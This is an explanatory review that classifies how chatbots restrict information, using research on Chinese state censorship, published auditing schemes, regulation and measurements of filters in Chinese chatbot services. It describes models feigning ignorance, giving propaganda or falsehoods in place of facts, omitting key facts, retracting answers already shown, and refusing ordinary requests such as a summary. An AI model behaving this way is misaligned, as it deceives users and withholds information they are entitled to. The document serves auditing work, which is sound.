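# Forms of Information Control in Language Models: A Classification from Censorship Research

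## What research on state censorship found

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from an enormous body of text and then writes text in reply to requests. People put questions to chatbots, which run on these models, much as they once put them to search engines and encyclopaedias. A chatbot can keep information from the person asking by declining to answer, changing the subject, leaving out the facts that matter, or giving an official account in place of the true one. It can also repeat material that a government has published in such bulk that it dominates the text the model learned from. These are all forms of information control, which is any practice that systematically limits or shapes what people can learn about a subject, whether or not anyone can show intent. Censorship is information control that a government requires, or that others, often private companies, carry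 out under its pressure.

Researchers have no standard way of classifying information control in language models, but they understand state censorship much better. Political scientists have spent more than a decade measuring how governments limit what people read online, mostly in China, where the censorship system is very large and a few research teams found ways to observe it at work.

### Fear, friction and flooding

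Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, divides censorship into three mechanisms in her book *Censored* (2018). *Molly Roberts on Censored* (Chen, 2020) records her short account of them. One mechanism, fear, is the threat of punishment. A journalist who expects a report on a local protest to bring a visit from the police does not write it. Fear only works if the journalist knows both the rule and the penalty, which is a problem for a government because stating the rule tells people what they are not supposed to know.

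Friction makes information slower or harder to reach, and it works even on people who don't know it is there. Roberts's doctoral dissertation, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014), uses a slow website as its everyday example. In 2010 Google stopped filtering its search results in China. The government blocked the unfiltered Hong Kong site to which Google was sending mainland users, and slowed the company's other services so much that only about a quarter of requests to Gmail got through. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3% in 2013. Most of the young Gmail users whom Roberts interviewed that summer had moved to Chinese providers, and many did not know that the government was behind the delays. Some of the minority who did know kept using Google as a small act of protest. The fall in market share illustrates friction but is not a good measure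 of its effect, because the outright block and competition from Baidu, a strong local rival, also contributed.

Flooding hides information among other material. Someone who looks up a train crash, for example, might find pages of cheerful posts about a national holiday, with news of the crash further down. King, Pan and Roberts later studied posts that Chinese government workers had fabricated for such purposes. Flooding and friction both rely on readers' impatience. As Roberts told Farrell in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, most internet users have little patience, so making one thing slightly easier to reach and another slightly harder can greatly change what they read.

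Anyone can get around this kind of control with some effort. A virtual private network (VPN), software that routes a connection through another country, gets a user past the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. Roberts argues, against critics who take this as proof that the censorship fails, that a "tax on information" has most of the effect of a ban, because most people are busy, have no great interest in politics and will not go to even a little trouble for political news.

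The tax also avoids some of the problems that a ban creates for the government. Open censorship signals that there is something to hide, and it can prompt people to look for it. A slow page may have an ordinary technical cause, so the government can deny censoring it. A country that trades with the world cannot easily seal itself off, and a central government needs reports of problems in the provinces. Roberts describes a "dictator's dilemma" in which heavy repression can provoke a backlash and also keeps the ruler from learning about the population.

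Porous control sometimes fails. People search harder in a crisis because their safety may depend on it, and when the government blocked Instagram, many users who had never bothered with a VPN got one. Roberts also told Chen that the research behind the book concerns access to information and provides little evidence about its effect on opinions or protest.

### What Chinese censors deleted

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, compare two theories of which information a government chooses to restrict. Under the first, which they call state critique, censors remove criticism of the state, its leaders or its policies. Under the second, censors remove anything with collective-action potential, meaning anything that might help people organise, regardless of which side it takes.

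Chinese censors did much of their work by hand after posts were published, so a fast enough computer could save posts before they were deleted. The team's system downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, then repeatedly checked whether each one was still up. Deletions were easy to recognise because the sites put up a notice. Among the deletions that the team timed, most came within 24 hours. The sample contained about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to an online video game, and the team analysed about 127,000 of them, chosen at random.

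Censors removed about 13% of posts overall. The researchers had rated topics by political sensitivity beforehand, but these ratings predicted deletion rather poorly. Censors deleted 24% of posts in the most sensitive group, compared with 17% and 16% in the others. Timing and events were more informative. Online discussion comes in bursts, and the researchers found 87 of these, traced each to a real-world event, and sorted the events by type. They counted an event as collective action if it involved an offline protest or crowd, people who had organised protests before, or nationalist feeling that had led to protests in the past. Two coders working separately agreed on 86 of the 87 events.

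For each burst, the team then subtracted the deletion rate outside the burst from the rate within it. The difference averaged 27 percentage points for collective-action events, −1 for government policy and −4 for other news. One of the most heavily censored events had no political content. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, crowds in Zhejiang province rushed to buy salt because of a rumour that the iodine in it protected people against radiation.

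The most direct test compared how often censors deleted criticism and praise of the government. In posts about three collective-action events (Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia, and bombings in Fuzhou over the demolition of housing), censors removed about 80% of posts, whether they supported or attacked the government. They removed about 10% of posts on three sensitive policy subjects, including the one-child policy and corruption, again regardless of which side the posts took. For example, censors deleted a post that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised official compensation for lost homes, but left up one that called a city government shameless and greedy. The two exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors themselves, which were heavily deleted throughout the six-month study.

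This design covered only published posts, so it missed those that many Chinese sites hold for review before anyone can read them. If the sites held back mostly criticism, the 2013 result could be an artefact. *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2014) reports an experiment in which the same team addressed this by submitting its own posts. The team opened two accounts at each of 100 sites and submitted 1,200 different posts in three rounds between April and July 2013. The posts were 100 to 200 characters long, all written by native speakers and modelled on real ones. In each round, each account posted twice, either supporting the government on a collective-action event and criticising it on an unrelated policy, or criticising it on the event and supporting it on the policy. The team randomised which pair each account got, the order of the posts and the events they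 covered.

Writing about a collective-action event raised the probability of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Whether a post supported or opposed the government made almost no difference. Across twelve events, the estimated effects were close to zero, six positive and six negative. Posts about the annual democracy march in Hong Kong, and about a protest that took place almost entirely online, were censored no more than ordinary policy posts. Censors seem to have been concerned about crowds that might form on mainland streets.

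The experiment also revealed a crude system of pre-publication review, used by 66 of the 100 sites. It held 40% of all the posts for review, and 63% of those never appeared. Because it relied on keywords, it explained almost none of the difference in censorship between collective-action posts and the rest. If anything, it held back slightly more posts in favour of the government than against it, since people praising an anti-corruption policy, for example, tend to use the word "corruption".

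One team reached the same answer in two studies with different designs, which is strong evidence for the years 2011 to 2013. The researchers acknowledge that the studies leave out arrests, threats and whatever people never dared to write. Gallagher and Miller (2021) later complicated that answer in *Who not what*. They studied which users Chinese social media companies report to the government, and found that control often depends more on who is posting than on the content. That finding is hard to apply to a chatbot, which may have little information about the user.

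### Why a ruler might leave criticism standing

Protest is dangerous for the first few people and becomes much safer as the crowd grows. Whether someone joins depends on how many others they expect to see there, but people under a repressive government hide their views, so nobody knows how many would come. Readers learn from news of a gathering, even hostile news, that others are willing to act, which they may not learn from a complaint about a corrupt mayor.

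King and colleagues argue that the central government can learn from open criticism which local officials, such as mayors, are causing anger. It can then replace them and look responsive. The researchers expect this to prevent more unrest than slanting the news would. They had earlier cited research on regimes that collapsed after citizens gave up on the state and stopped bringing it their grievances. This explanation fits the pattern of deletions, but nobody has a written record of the leadership's own reasoning. The 2014 study also leaves open whether anyone designed the rule or whether it emerged from the habits of a large bureaucracy.

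### Companies as enforcers

Most of the people who delete posts in China work for private companies. The state sets general requirements, the companies decide what those mean in practice, and regulators can fine or shut down companies that decide wrongly. Researchers call this delegated enforcement.

To study censorship from the inside, King and colleagues set up a Chinese discussion forum, closed to the public, and asked the software supplier's support staff how to stay within the rules. The software's automatic review was off by default, but it offered many options for reviewing posts by keyword, user, internet address or time of day, and for deleting them in batches. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. Interviews with people in the business revealed considerable uncertainty about what the government actually required. The researchers suspect that this uncertainty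 is partly useful to the government, since people are more cautious when they don't know exactly what is forbidden.

The rules for chatbots take the same approach. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services open to the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans, among other things, content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or social stability, or harms the nation's image. Article 9 holds the provider responsible as the producer of the content. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model through further training, and report to the authorities. Penalties can include suspension of the service, and criminal liability if a crime has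 occurred.

Article 17 also requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. This wording is close to the concept of collective-action potential. An earlier draft required an assessment from every provider (Library of Congress, 2023). Article 4 is much broader. Its ban on "harming the nation's image" could cover a lot of the criticism that censors left alone in 2011, so a company that reads the Measures literally will restrict more than the censors did.

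Regulators check whether companies comply. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, count 238 services that completed the filing in 2024, and describe a campaign from April to July 2025 in which the internet regulator had companies tighten their filters for politically sensitive content. Since November 2025, a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has also turned the vague phrases into quantities. Its reference methods for assessment include a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, updated weekly, and two banks of at least 500 test questions each, one of questions the model must refuse and one of questions it must not refuse. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which have to pass the assessment, were among the organisations that drafted the standard.

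### Where a chatbot's answer can be shaped

The developer of a chatbot can intervene at several points, starting with the training text, while a social media company has one obvious point, the post. Under the Chinese standard, providers are to sample every source and discard any in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". Training text can also have gaps that the developer did not choose. Pan and Xu point out that years of deletion have left little about protests in the Chinese-language text available for training.

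Next, in a second round of training, people or other models write or rate sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. The model can learn at this stage to decline a question or to answer it in a certain tone.

The remaining places where information can be controlled are in the service that runs the finished model. Its operator can add written instructions to the start of every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Separate programs can check the user's message before the model receives it, and check the answer before or while the user reads it. These filters may look for keywords or use a small model of their own. Many chatbots also search the web and write their answers from the pages they find, so whatever a government has removed from those pages or buried in them affects the answer too, even if nobody has altered the model.

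Training builds restrictions into the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, observe that every copy of the model has these restrictions, including one that a company on another continent downloads and runs, while a filter restricts only the service that uses it. A user who gets a refusal usually can't tell whether training or a filter produced it.

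### Target and enforcement

Liu and colleagues also distinguish a control system's target from its enforcement, which a simple count of refusals does not separate. The target is what the system restricts, and enforcement is how broadly, in what form and how firmly it does so. In the Chinese studies, the target was discussion of events that might lead people to gather in the streets. Some sites enforced this with a keyword check, which made many errors, followed by human readers, who corrected most of them.

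Liu and colleagues argue that a state's censorship targets can carry over to a language model even though the enforcement changes. A developer can teach a model which subjects are dangerous, but it has no use for the complaints that make criticism valuable to a government. The model also acts on requests rather than posts, so the restriction can reach tasks such as drafting a letter or translating a leaflet. Hardly anyone sees the restriction, because a refusal appears only to the person who made the request. Liu and colleagues expect a company's model to refuse too much if the company risks a penalty for each forbidden answer but none for a needless refusal.

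The 2025 standard complicates that prediction because needless refusals now also count against a provider. Providers must answer every question except those that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content. The bank of questions that a model should not refuse includes some on China's political system and history, but the answers must still avoid everything on the list of forbidden content. A chatbot can meet both requirements by replying with generalities or the official account, and a count of refusals would not detect such answers.

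## Sorting model behaviours into forms of information control

A classification has to cover more than refusals. No published scheme is standard, so the one below combines ideas from several sources into five forms: refusal, deflection, omission, substitution and flooding. The term flooding and the idea of asking how each form affects the reader come from Roberts. The distinction between open and silent withholding comes from *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025), and the attention to false answers comes mainly from Pan and Xu.

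### The five forms

A **refusal** is a response that openly withholds an answer. It may be an apology, a stock sentence or an error message. If it replaces an answer already partly or wholly on the screen, it is a retraction. In Roberts's terms, a refusal is friction, because the user can still get the information but has to look elsewhere. The user can see that an answer is missing, but usually not why.

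In a **deflection**, the chatbot changes the subject, recommends an official channel, or offers generalities that would fit almost any question, without either declining or answering. This is also friction, with a little of the distraction Roberts describes under flooding, since the user gets something else to read. The reply looks polite and roughly relevant, so the user may take a moment to notice that it contains no answer.

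In an **omission**, the model answers the question but leaves out key facts. Every sentence can be true, and the answer looks ordinary to the user. The nearest counterpart in censorship is friction that a government can deny causing, such as a slow website. An omission is similarly deniable because every short answer leaves something out, so it is hard to prove that a particular gap is deliberate.

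A **substitution** replaces the facts with an official narrative or a falsehood. It has no exact match in Roberts's scheme. It resembles flooding because favoured material displaces the facts, but it needs only one reply rather than a great volume of posts. Again, the user sees an ordinary answer, often a confident one.

**Flooding** keeps the meaning Roberts gave it. Favoured material is so abundant in the training data or the search results that it dominates what the model writes. The user sees an ordinary answer, perhaps with sources. This can happen without anyone at the company that built the chatbot deciding that it should.

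### Labelling one response

An auditor can label a single response by asking four questions about it. Before reading any responses, the auditor writes a reference list of the few facts a competent short answer must contain.

1. Does the response decline, in whole or in part? If so, it is a refusal.
2. If it does not decline, does it address the question? If not, it is a deflection.
3. If it answers at least part of the question, does that answer contain the key facts on the reference list? If not, it is an omission.
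4. Does it assert an official position or a falsehood as fact, on the matter that the person asked about? If so, it is a substitution.

The fourth question applies whatever the answers to the others. For example, "I can't discuss people who tried to harm China" is both a refusal and a substitution. The words "as fact" matter because a good answer about a dissident may well report that the government considers him a criminal, but an answer that simply calls him one has adopted the government's position.

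Responses often need more than one label. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, had people code 128 Chinese-language answers from four models and allowed several labels for each answer. Coders labelled 94% of the answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as propaganda, 22% as factually wrong and 12% as evasive. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so some answers must have had at least two of the labels. If coders had to choose one label per answer, the count for each form would depend on an arbitrary rule about which label takes priority.

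The weakest part of the procedure is the reference list, because somebody has to decide what belongs on it. Pan and Xu specify the key parts of a correct answer themselves. For example, an answer about Gao Yu must say that she is a journalist who was arrested. Noels and colleagues instead count a point as expected if a set share of the models' responses mention it. The researchers then don't have to choose the facts, but this method cannot detect anything that most models leave out, and models that learned from similar text may well have the same gaps. A written list can catch those gaps, but it depends on its author's judgement, so an auditor should publish the list.

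For the question "Who was Liu Xiaobo?", the reference list has three facts, taken from Pan and Xu's description: Liu won the Nobel Peace Prize, he called for political reform and an end to single-party rule, and the Chinese government imprisoned him. The answers in the following table are constructed examples, not model outputs.

| Form | Constructed answer | Labels under the procedure |
|---|---|---|
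| Refusal | "Sorry, I can't discuss this topic." | Refusal |
| Deflection | "China has many notable writers. Would you like to hear about Mo Yan, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature?" | Deflection |
| Omission | "Liu Xiaobo (1955–2017) was a Chinese writer and literary critic who taught at Beijing Normal University." | Omission: everything in it is true, but all three facts are missing |
| Substitution | "Liu Xiaobo was a criminal who tried to subvert the state. Hostile foreign forces gave him a prize in order to attack China." | Substitution, and omission because it never explains what he called for |
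| Flooding | "Liu Xiaobo was a Chinese writer who went to prison for inciting subversion. Many people criticised his 2010 Nobel Peace Prize as interference in China's internal affairs." | Omission: the call for reform is missing. Possibly substitution, depending on how the auditor reads "many people" |

A substitution can also be a falsehood with no propaganda in it, like the answer Pan and Xu recorded that described Liu as a Japanese scientist.

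The last row of the table shows why a single answer is not enough to identify flooding. The chatbot could write the same two sentences because a developer trained it to, because it took them from one web page it had just found, or because it learned the phrasing from thousands of state media articles. Only the last would be flooding. The other four labels describe what a response does, but flooding describes where its content came from, so identifying flooding requires evidence from outside the answer. An auditor would need to know how much state material is in the training data or the search results, and whether the model's answers change when there is more of it.

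### How the published schemes compare

Noels and colleagues examined how 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia describe political figures. They define hard censorship as an explicit refusal or an entirely off-topic reply, and soft censorship as the selective omission or downplaying of important points. They used a judge model, a language model that classifies another model's responses, to compare each description with the person's Wikipedia page. They excluded any reply that did not broadly match the page as a probable hallucination, reasoning that a company is unlikely to deliberately steer its model into making things up. By this test, about 8.8% of the 156,486 replies were hallucinations, while 3.3% were refusals. Excluding random errors is sensible, but the same rule can exclude a false answer about a dissident, so the scheme leaves out much of substitution.

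Pan and Xu count refusals separately and sort completely inaccurate answers into three patterns. Refutation disputes the premise of the question, avoidance leaves out key information, and fabrication invents facts. Frank uses a simpler division, in which a model given a sensitive question can refuse, steer or answer factually. Frank's human coding adds a label for evasion, which is close to deflection, and the coders agreed least on that label.

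The most detailed scheme is a twelve-label rubric in *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025), written as instructions for a judge model. A *direct refusal* rejects the request. *Deflection with alternative* rejects the request and offers something more acceptable, such as help explaining something honestly to an employer instead of lying. Despite its name, it counts as a refusal in the five-form classification because it openly declines. *Feigned ignorance* means claiming not to know well-established facts. One example under this label is a response to a question about Tiananmen Square in 1989 that describes New Year lanterns and dumplings and never mentions the protests.

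Five of the labels describe ways of evading a question. *Extreme vagueness* means giving an answer so general that it contains almost no information, and *topic redirection* means moving to a safer part of the subject. *Hypothetical framing* means hedging everything until the answer has no practical use. *Moral lecturing* means discussing why the person should not have asked, and *question invalidation* means dismissing the question on formal grounds. In the rubric's example of question invalidation, someone asks why people call Xi Jinping the "Chairman of Everything", and the model replies only that this is not an official title.

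In *reframing*, or sanitisation, the model appears to comply but turns to technical or administrative detail, such as discussing data collection when asked about famines. *Misinformation* presents a distorted version of events as true. *Propaganda replacement* gives praise for leaders, or instructions to trust official sources, instead of an answer. The final label, *nonsensical response*, covers corrupted or endlessly repeating text.

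Despite this detail, the judge model returns only "refusal" or "not refusal". This suits a study that needs a single score, but it puts a one-line apology and a page of propaganda in the same category. The rubric also contradicts itself. The judge must not consider whether a response is factually correct, but it cannot recognise misinformation or the denial of a documented event without doing so. Feigned ignorance cannot be identified from one response at all, because that requires separate evidence that the model knows the answer.

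The following table lines up the four schemes. The matches are approximate, and several labels fall under more than one form.

| Form | Noels and colleagues | Pan and Xu | Frank | García-Ferrero and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Hard censorship | Refusal to respond | Refuse | Direct refusal; deflection with alternative; feigned ignorance |
| Deflection | Hard censorship, if entirely off-topic | Refutation, if it only disputes the question | Evasion (human coding) | Extreme vagueness; topic redirection; hypothetical framing; moral lecturing; question invalidation; reframing |
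| Omission | Soft censorship | Avoidance | No separate label | Reframing; feigned ignorance, if the reply answers but skips the main event |
| Substitution | Mostly excluded as hallucination | Fabrication; refutation, if it denies a fact | Steer; propaganda and wrong facts (human coding) | Misinformation; propaganda replacement |
| Flooding | None | None | None | None |
| Outside the five forms | Hallucination | None | Answer factually | Nonsensical response |

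### Where the comparison with state censorship is weak

Fear has no obvious counterpart in a model's answers, since an answer does not punish anyone. The closest counterpart is in the service around the model. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found censorship at the level of the response, the conversation and the account. On Baidu's Ernie Bot, for instance, some questions brought a suggestion to change the subject, and the earlier conversation then disappeared from the user's history. Pan and Xu also mention possible account suspensions after repeated blocked questions. Users who expect to lose their accounts may stop asking, which would be fear in Roberts's sense, but an auditor who only labels answers would not detect it. Companies have a clearer reason for fear, because they face penalties for what their models write.

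A second difference is that only the person who asked sees a refusal. King and colleagues could count deletions by watching public sites, but researchers studying chatbots have to ask the questions themselves, so they can find restrictions only on subjects they think to ask about. Public backlash is also less likely, because users encounter refusals separately.

For this classification, the most important difference between platforms and models is that a platform removes text, while a model produces it. A researcher who saved a post before it was deleted knows exactly what readers lost. A chatbot's answer has no original, so an auditor can find an omission only by comparing the answer with a list of expected content that somebody has written. The model also usually gives some kind of reply in place of the missing content, which, as Pan and Xu observe, makes the suppression less obvious than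 a removal or a blocked page.

This also complicates the idea of friction somewhat. Pan and Xu follow Roberts in treating an inaccurate answer as one that makes correct information harder to get. That describes a refusal well, because the user knows there is more to find, as does a person who gives up on a slow website. But a person who gets a fluent, incomplete answer may have no reason to keep looking, and then it doesn't matter how hard the truth is to find.

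### The dispute over what counts as control

Pan and Xu use the narrowest definition of censorship, which requires a government mandate. This is close to the word's meaning in political science, but a chatbot's reply does not show whether there was a mandate. They caution that their comparison of Chinese and other models cannot establish that regulation caused the differences between them.

Noels and colleagues first define censorship as deliberate restriction, then drop the requirement of intent in a footnote because it is often impossible to tell whether a restriction was intentional. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) define a refusal as any case in which a model declines, whether for ethical reasons, for safety or because it lacks the information. They treat censorship as the subset of refusals that suppress politically sensitive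 content, often because of outside norms, regulations or pressure. They acknowledge that some censorship, such as selective framing and the rewriting of history, does not involve refusal, and they exclude these forms from their study.

Others would include a company's own policies. In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an article and a report on the use of AI in the war in Gaza. Copilot declined, citing blocked content, and declined again on a later attempt. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all produced summaries. El Touny regards the refusal as closer to censorship than to protection, although nothing in the account suggests that a government asked for it. This is one user's experience and doesn't show how often such refusals happen, but it is a clear example of what the narrow definition excludes.

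In the United States, the question has also become one of consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In July 2026 it published a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) for comment. Under the proposal, a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers a model's outputs toward an undisclosed ideological aim. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), a summary from the law firm Covington, explains the reasoning. Companies present their systems as accurate and objective, and consumers rely on this, so a conflicting hidden aim misleads them. Errors caused by the technology's limits generally do not raise the same concern. Companies can reduce their risk by disclosing the aim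 prominently, but a line in the terms of service is not enough.

The aim can come from outside the company. The FTC (2026) objected to Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, saying the law appears to coerce companies into altering outputs to serve the state's ideological objectives. The law can make AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their systems, and the FTC thinks a company might change its model's answers to avoid that liability. The FTC argues that federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it in this way.

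Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF (2026), three American digital rights groups, asked the Commission to withdraw the proposal. One of their arguments, a technical one, is that there is no unaltered model for a developer to return to, because a model is unsuitable for many useful tasks after its first round of training, and the next round requires people to choose which answers are better. They also write that individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong, but that accuracy does not apply to a model's behaviour as a whole.

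Their other main argument is constitutional. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about what to display as protected expression, and the groups see a developer's choices the same way. They compare the proposal to an agency telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a permanent disclaimer. They also object that the proposal is not neutral, since its examples of distortion include correcting for "historical injustices" and pursuing "so-called 'equity'". They warn that a future Commission could use the same power against what a model writes about climate science or vaccines.

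The National Consumer Law Center's statement *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the assumption that removing bias from a system makes it less accurate. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, finds the Commission's premise speculative because all but one of its examples are hypothetical. Calvert prefers the approach of Meta's Oversight Board, which measured how readily models criticise different governments and admitted that it could not determine the causes.

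The argument that no neutral model exists is strongest against claims of omission, because somebody has to decide what an answer should have included. It is much weaker against claims of substitution, since the critics accept that a single statement of fact can be false. The Commission also accuses Colorado of government interference, and its critics accuse the Commission of the same. Under Pan and Xu's definition, a company would be censoring if it removed material from its model's answers because the Commission required it to.

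In practice, an auditor can record the form of a response separately from its cause. The labels describe only what the response does. Calling a pattern of such responses "censorship" requires further evidence that a government demanded it or applied pressure. Without that evidence, "information control" is the safer term.

### Ignorance, hallucination and preventing harm

Even that term applies only to systematic practices. One poor answer about Liu Xiaobo may mean only that the model has little information about him, so an auditor has to rule out ordinary explanations like this one.

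Ignorance is the simplest of these. El Touny condenses a taxonomy by von Recum and colleagues that divides refusals into those where the model should not answer, such as for legal or privacy reasons, and those where it cannot, such as when the event happened after its training. Whether the same model answers under other conditions, such as in another language, is a better guide to the kind of refusal than its wording. Frank found that GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered all 32 of the study's sensitive questions in English but refused in Chinese on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. This test is less conclusive for omissions, because a model may recall a fact more reliably in one language than in another. Censors can also cause ignorance by deleting text the model would have learned from.

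Hallucinations are harder to separate from control because both can give the user the same false sentence. Pan and Xu count completely inaccurate answers as a signal of censorship, but note that some come from models with little knowledge of the subject. An auditor could test for control with matched prompts, which are identical except for one feature. For example, the auditor could ask the same question about dissidents and about equally obscure poets. If the model invents careers for both at the same rate, there is no sign of political control. If it invents them much more often for the dissidents, ignorance is unlikely to explain the difference.

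Refusals that prevent harm are deliberate and systematic, so the definition of information control, taken literally, covers even a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent. The classification excludes such refusals, but researchers disagree about how to recognise them. García-Ferrero and colleagues do not try to distinguish them in their rubric. They include a request for help with fake identity documents alongside questions about Tiananmen in their examples, and they instruct the judge not to assess whether the prompt was appropriate.

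Yadav and colleagues designed a test for the difference. They assembled 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, half from tweets that X had removed or that governments had asked it to withhold, and half from questions sensitive in China that a model had adapted to other countries. They then replaced each prompt with a bland request asking whether the model could answer questions about the same topics, and compared how often models refused the two versions. Their measure of susceptibility is:

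susceptibility = 1 − (refusal rate on the bland version ÷ refusal rate on the original)

If a model refuses 40% of the original prompts and 10% of the bland ones, its susceptibility is 0.75, meaning that three quarters of the refusals have disappeared. The paper counts a refusal of the bland version as censorship, because nothing harmful is left in the request. Elsewhere, however, it takes the opposite view and treats a fall in refusals as the sign of censorship, on the grounds that political content must have caused the original refusals. A model can also easily appear open on this test by saying that it can answer questions about a topic, which gives the user no information.

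Frank asks about the same subject in wording that ranges from neutral to provocative. Several Chinese models refused even a plain question about what happened at Tiananmen Square, whereas Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only provocative versions, such as one calling Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator. Frank concludes that refusing a topic however it is phrased indicates political control, and that refusing only inflammatory wording indicates a safety rule. The first conclusion is convincing, since a neutral question about a historical event gives nobody the means to do harm. The second is less convincing because a model that restricts collective action, as the Chinese censors did, could answer every neutral question about a protest but refuse to help write a leaflet for one, and Frank's test would classify it as merely cautious.

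## Refusal: where it is produced and how often it occurs

Refusals are the easiest form of information control to count, but their source is harder to identify. "Sorry, I can't answer that" may come from the model or from a filter, and the source affects who else will get the same refusal and whether it is worth asking again.

### Kinds of refusal

Noels and colleagues sort refusals into three kinds, which suggest different sources. An *error refusal* is a failure message in place of a response, such as "Blocked for safety reasons". It is the clearest sign of a filter, because a model can write an apology but cannot make the service return an error.

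A *canned refusal* is a stock denial. If questions about many different people return exactly the same text, the researchers assume that someone wrote it in advance and that a filter substitutes it for the model's answer. They treat every other refusal as a *generated refusal*, which the model writes itself because of its training. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it may generate a refusal to a question one time and answer the same question the next.

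The team prompted 14 models with "Tell me about" followed by the name of each of 2,371 politicians, diplomats, activists and other political figures, in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. Refusals were rare overall, but the kind varied by model. Only DeepSeek and Google's Gemini returned errors. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT gave stock denials, as Baidu's Wenxiaoyan did on rare occasions. Every model wrote some refusals in its own words, and YandexGPT, Alibaba's Qwen and the French company Mistral's model did so most often.

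The two Russian models refused most in Russian and about people born in Russia, which suggests that their makers set the restrictions with a home audience in mind. The language with the most refusals is not always the makers' own, since Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek all refused most in Arabic. Some generated refusals contained only a statement that the model had no information about the person, which may have been true.

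The researchers ran Gemini once with almost all of its safety filters off and once with the default settings that ordinary users get. Errors were far more common with the default settings. The two runs used different versions of Gemini, so the filters may not account for the whole difference.

This scheme omits retraction, in which a refusal replaces an answer already on the screen, because the researchers looked only at final responses. Retraction happens because chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it. A filter checks the text as it grows, and if it finds something forbidden, the service replaces everything with a stock refusal.

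On 17 November 2026, AIthropology Lab put six questions about feminism in China to nine models, in Spanish and Chinese, and twice saw text appear and then vanish (*The answers that disappear*, 2026). In one case, the lab's question to DeepSeek, in Spanish, was about whether feminist content and users get removed from Weibo and similar Chinese sites. DeepSeek displays the notes its model writes before answering, and the lab saved these after a few seconds. By then the model had found 29 search results, opened five pages and begun to summarise them. The notes included the fact, which the lab confirmed, that China's internet regulator lists the promotion of "extreme feminism" among the targets of its clean-up campaigns. All of this text was then replaced by a one-line message that the question was beyond DeepSeek's current scope.

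*Controlling information in the age of AI* reports a similar case. DeepSeek was listing Chinese Nobel laureates, and the whole list vanished as soon as "Liu", the start of Liu Xiaobo's name, appeared.

These few examples do not show how common retractions are. But a retraction is unusually informative about its cause. The model was already giving the information, so neither ignorance nor training to refuse can explain the result. An auditor who saves only the final text will miss the retraction and record a stock denial.

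### Filters in five Chinese chatbot services

The best evidence on where services block answers comes from the data that passes between a user's browser and the company's servers. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, recorded and decrypted this traffic for five services. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 sensitive questions and prepared each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. Over a week in March 2025, their software typed each question into each chatbot's website five times, as a person would. The team then compared what the server sent with what the screen showed.

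All five services had filters for both the user's question and the model's answer. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi could also stop after searching the web but before answering. The table counts the three language versions of each question separately.

| Service | Company | Questions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Most common point of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Baidu | 186 | Answer (79% of blocks) |
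| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 117 | Answer (53%) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 88 | Answer (62%) |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 62 | Question (74%) |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 14 | Question (89%) |

All five companies work under the same regulations, yet Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many questions as Doubao. This difference fits the pattern of delegated enforcement on social media. The count covers only blocking by filters, so a low count doesn't mean that Doubao answered the other questions well.

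When the question filter on DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question, it did so in all five attempts. The answer filters were much less predictable. In 349 cases a question triggered a service's answer filter at least once, but in only 29 of them did it do so every time, because the model words its answer differently on each attempt and only some versions contain a term that triggers the filter. The questions that triggered it every time tend to be hard to answer without a forbidden term. For example, DeepSeek's filter reliably blocked answers to "Who is the leader of China?", since a correct answer has to name Xi Jinping.

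Much of the blocked material reached the user's computer anyway. On DeepSeek and Qwen, the blocked answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones. Baidu-Chat sent the full answer, but the web page displayed only part of it, sometimes just a word or two. When a service stopped after the search stage, it had already sent the links it found. In each case, the service withheld information from the reader that the system had already produced or found.

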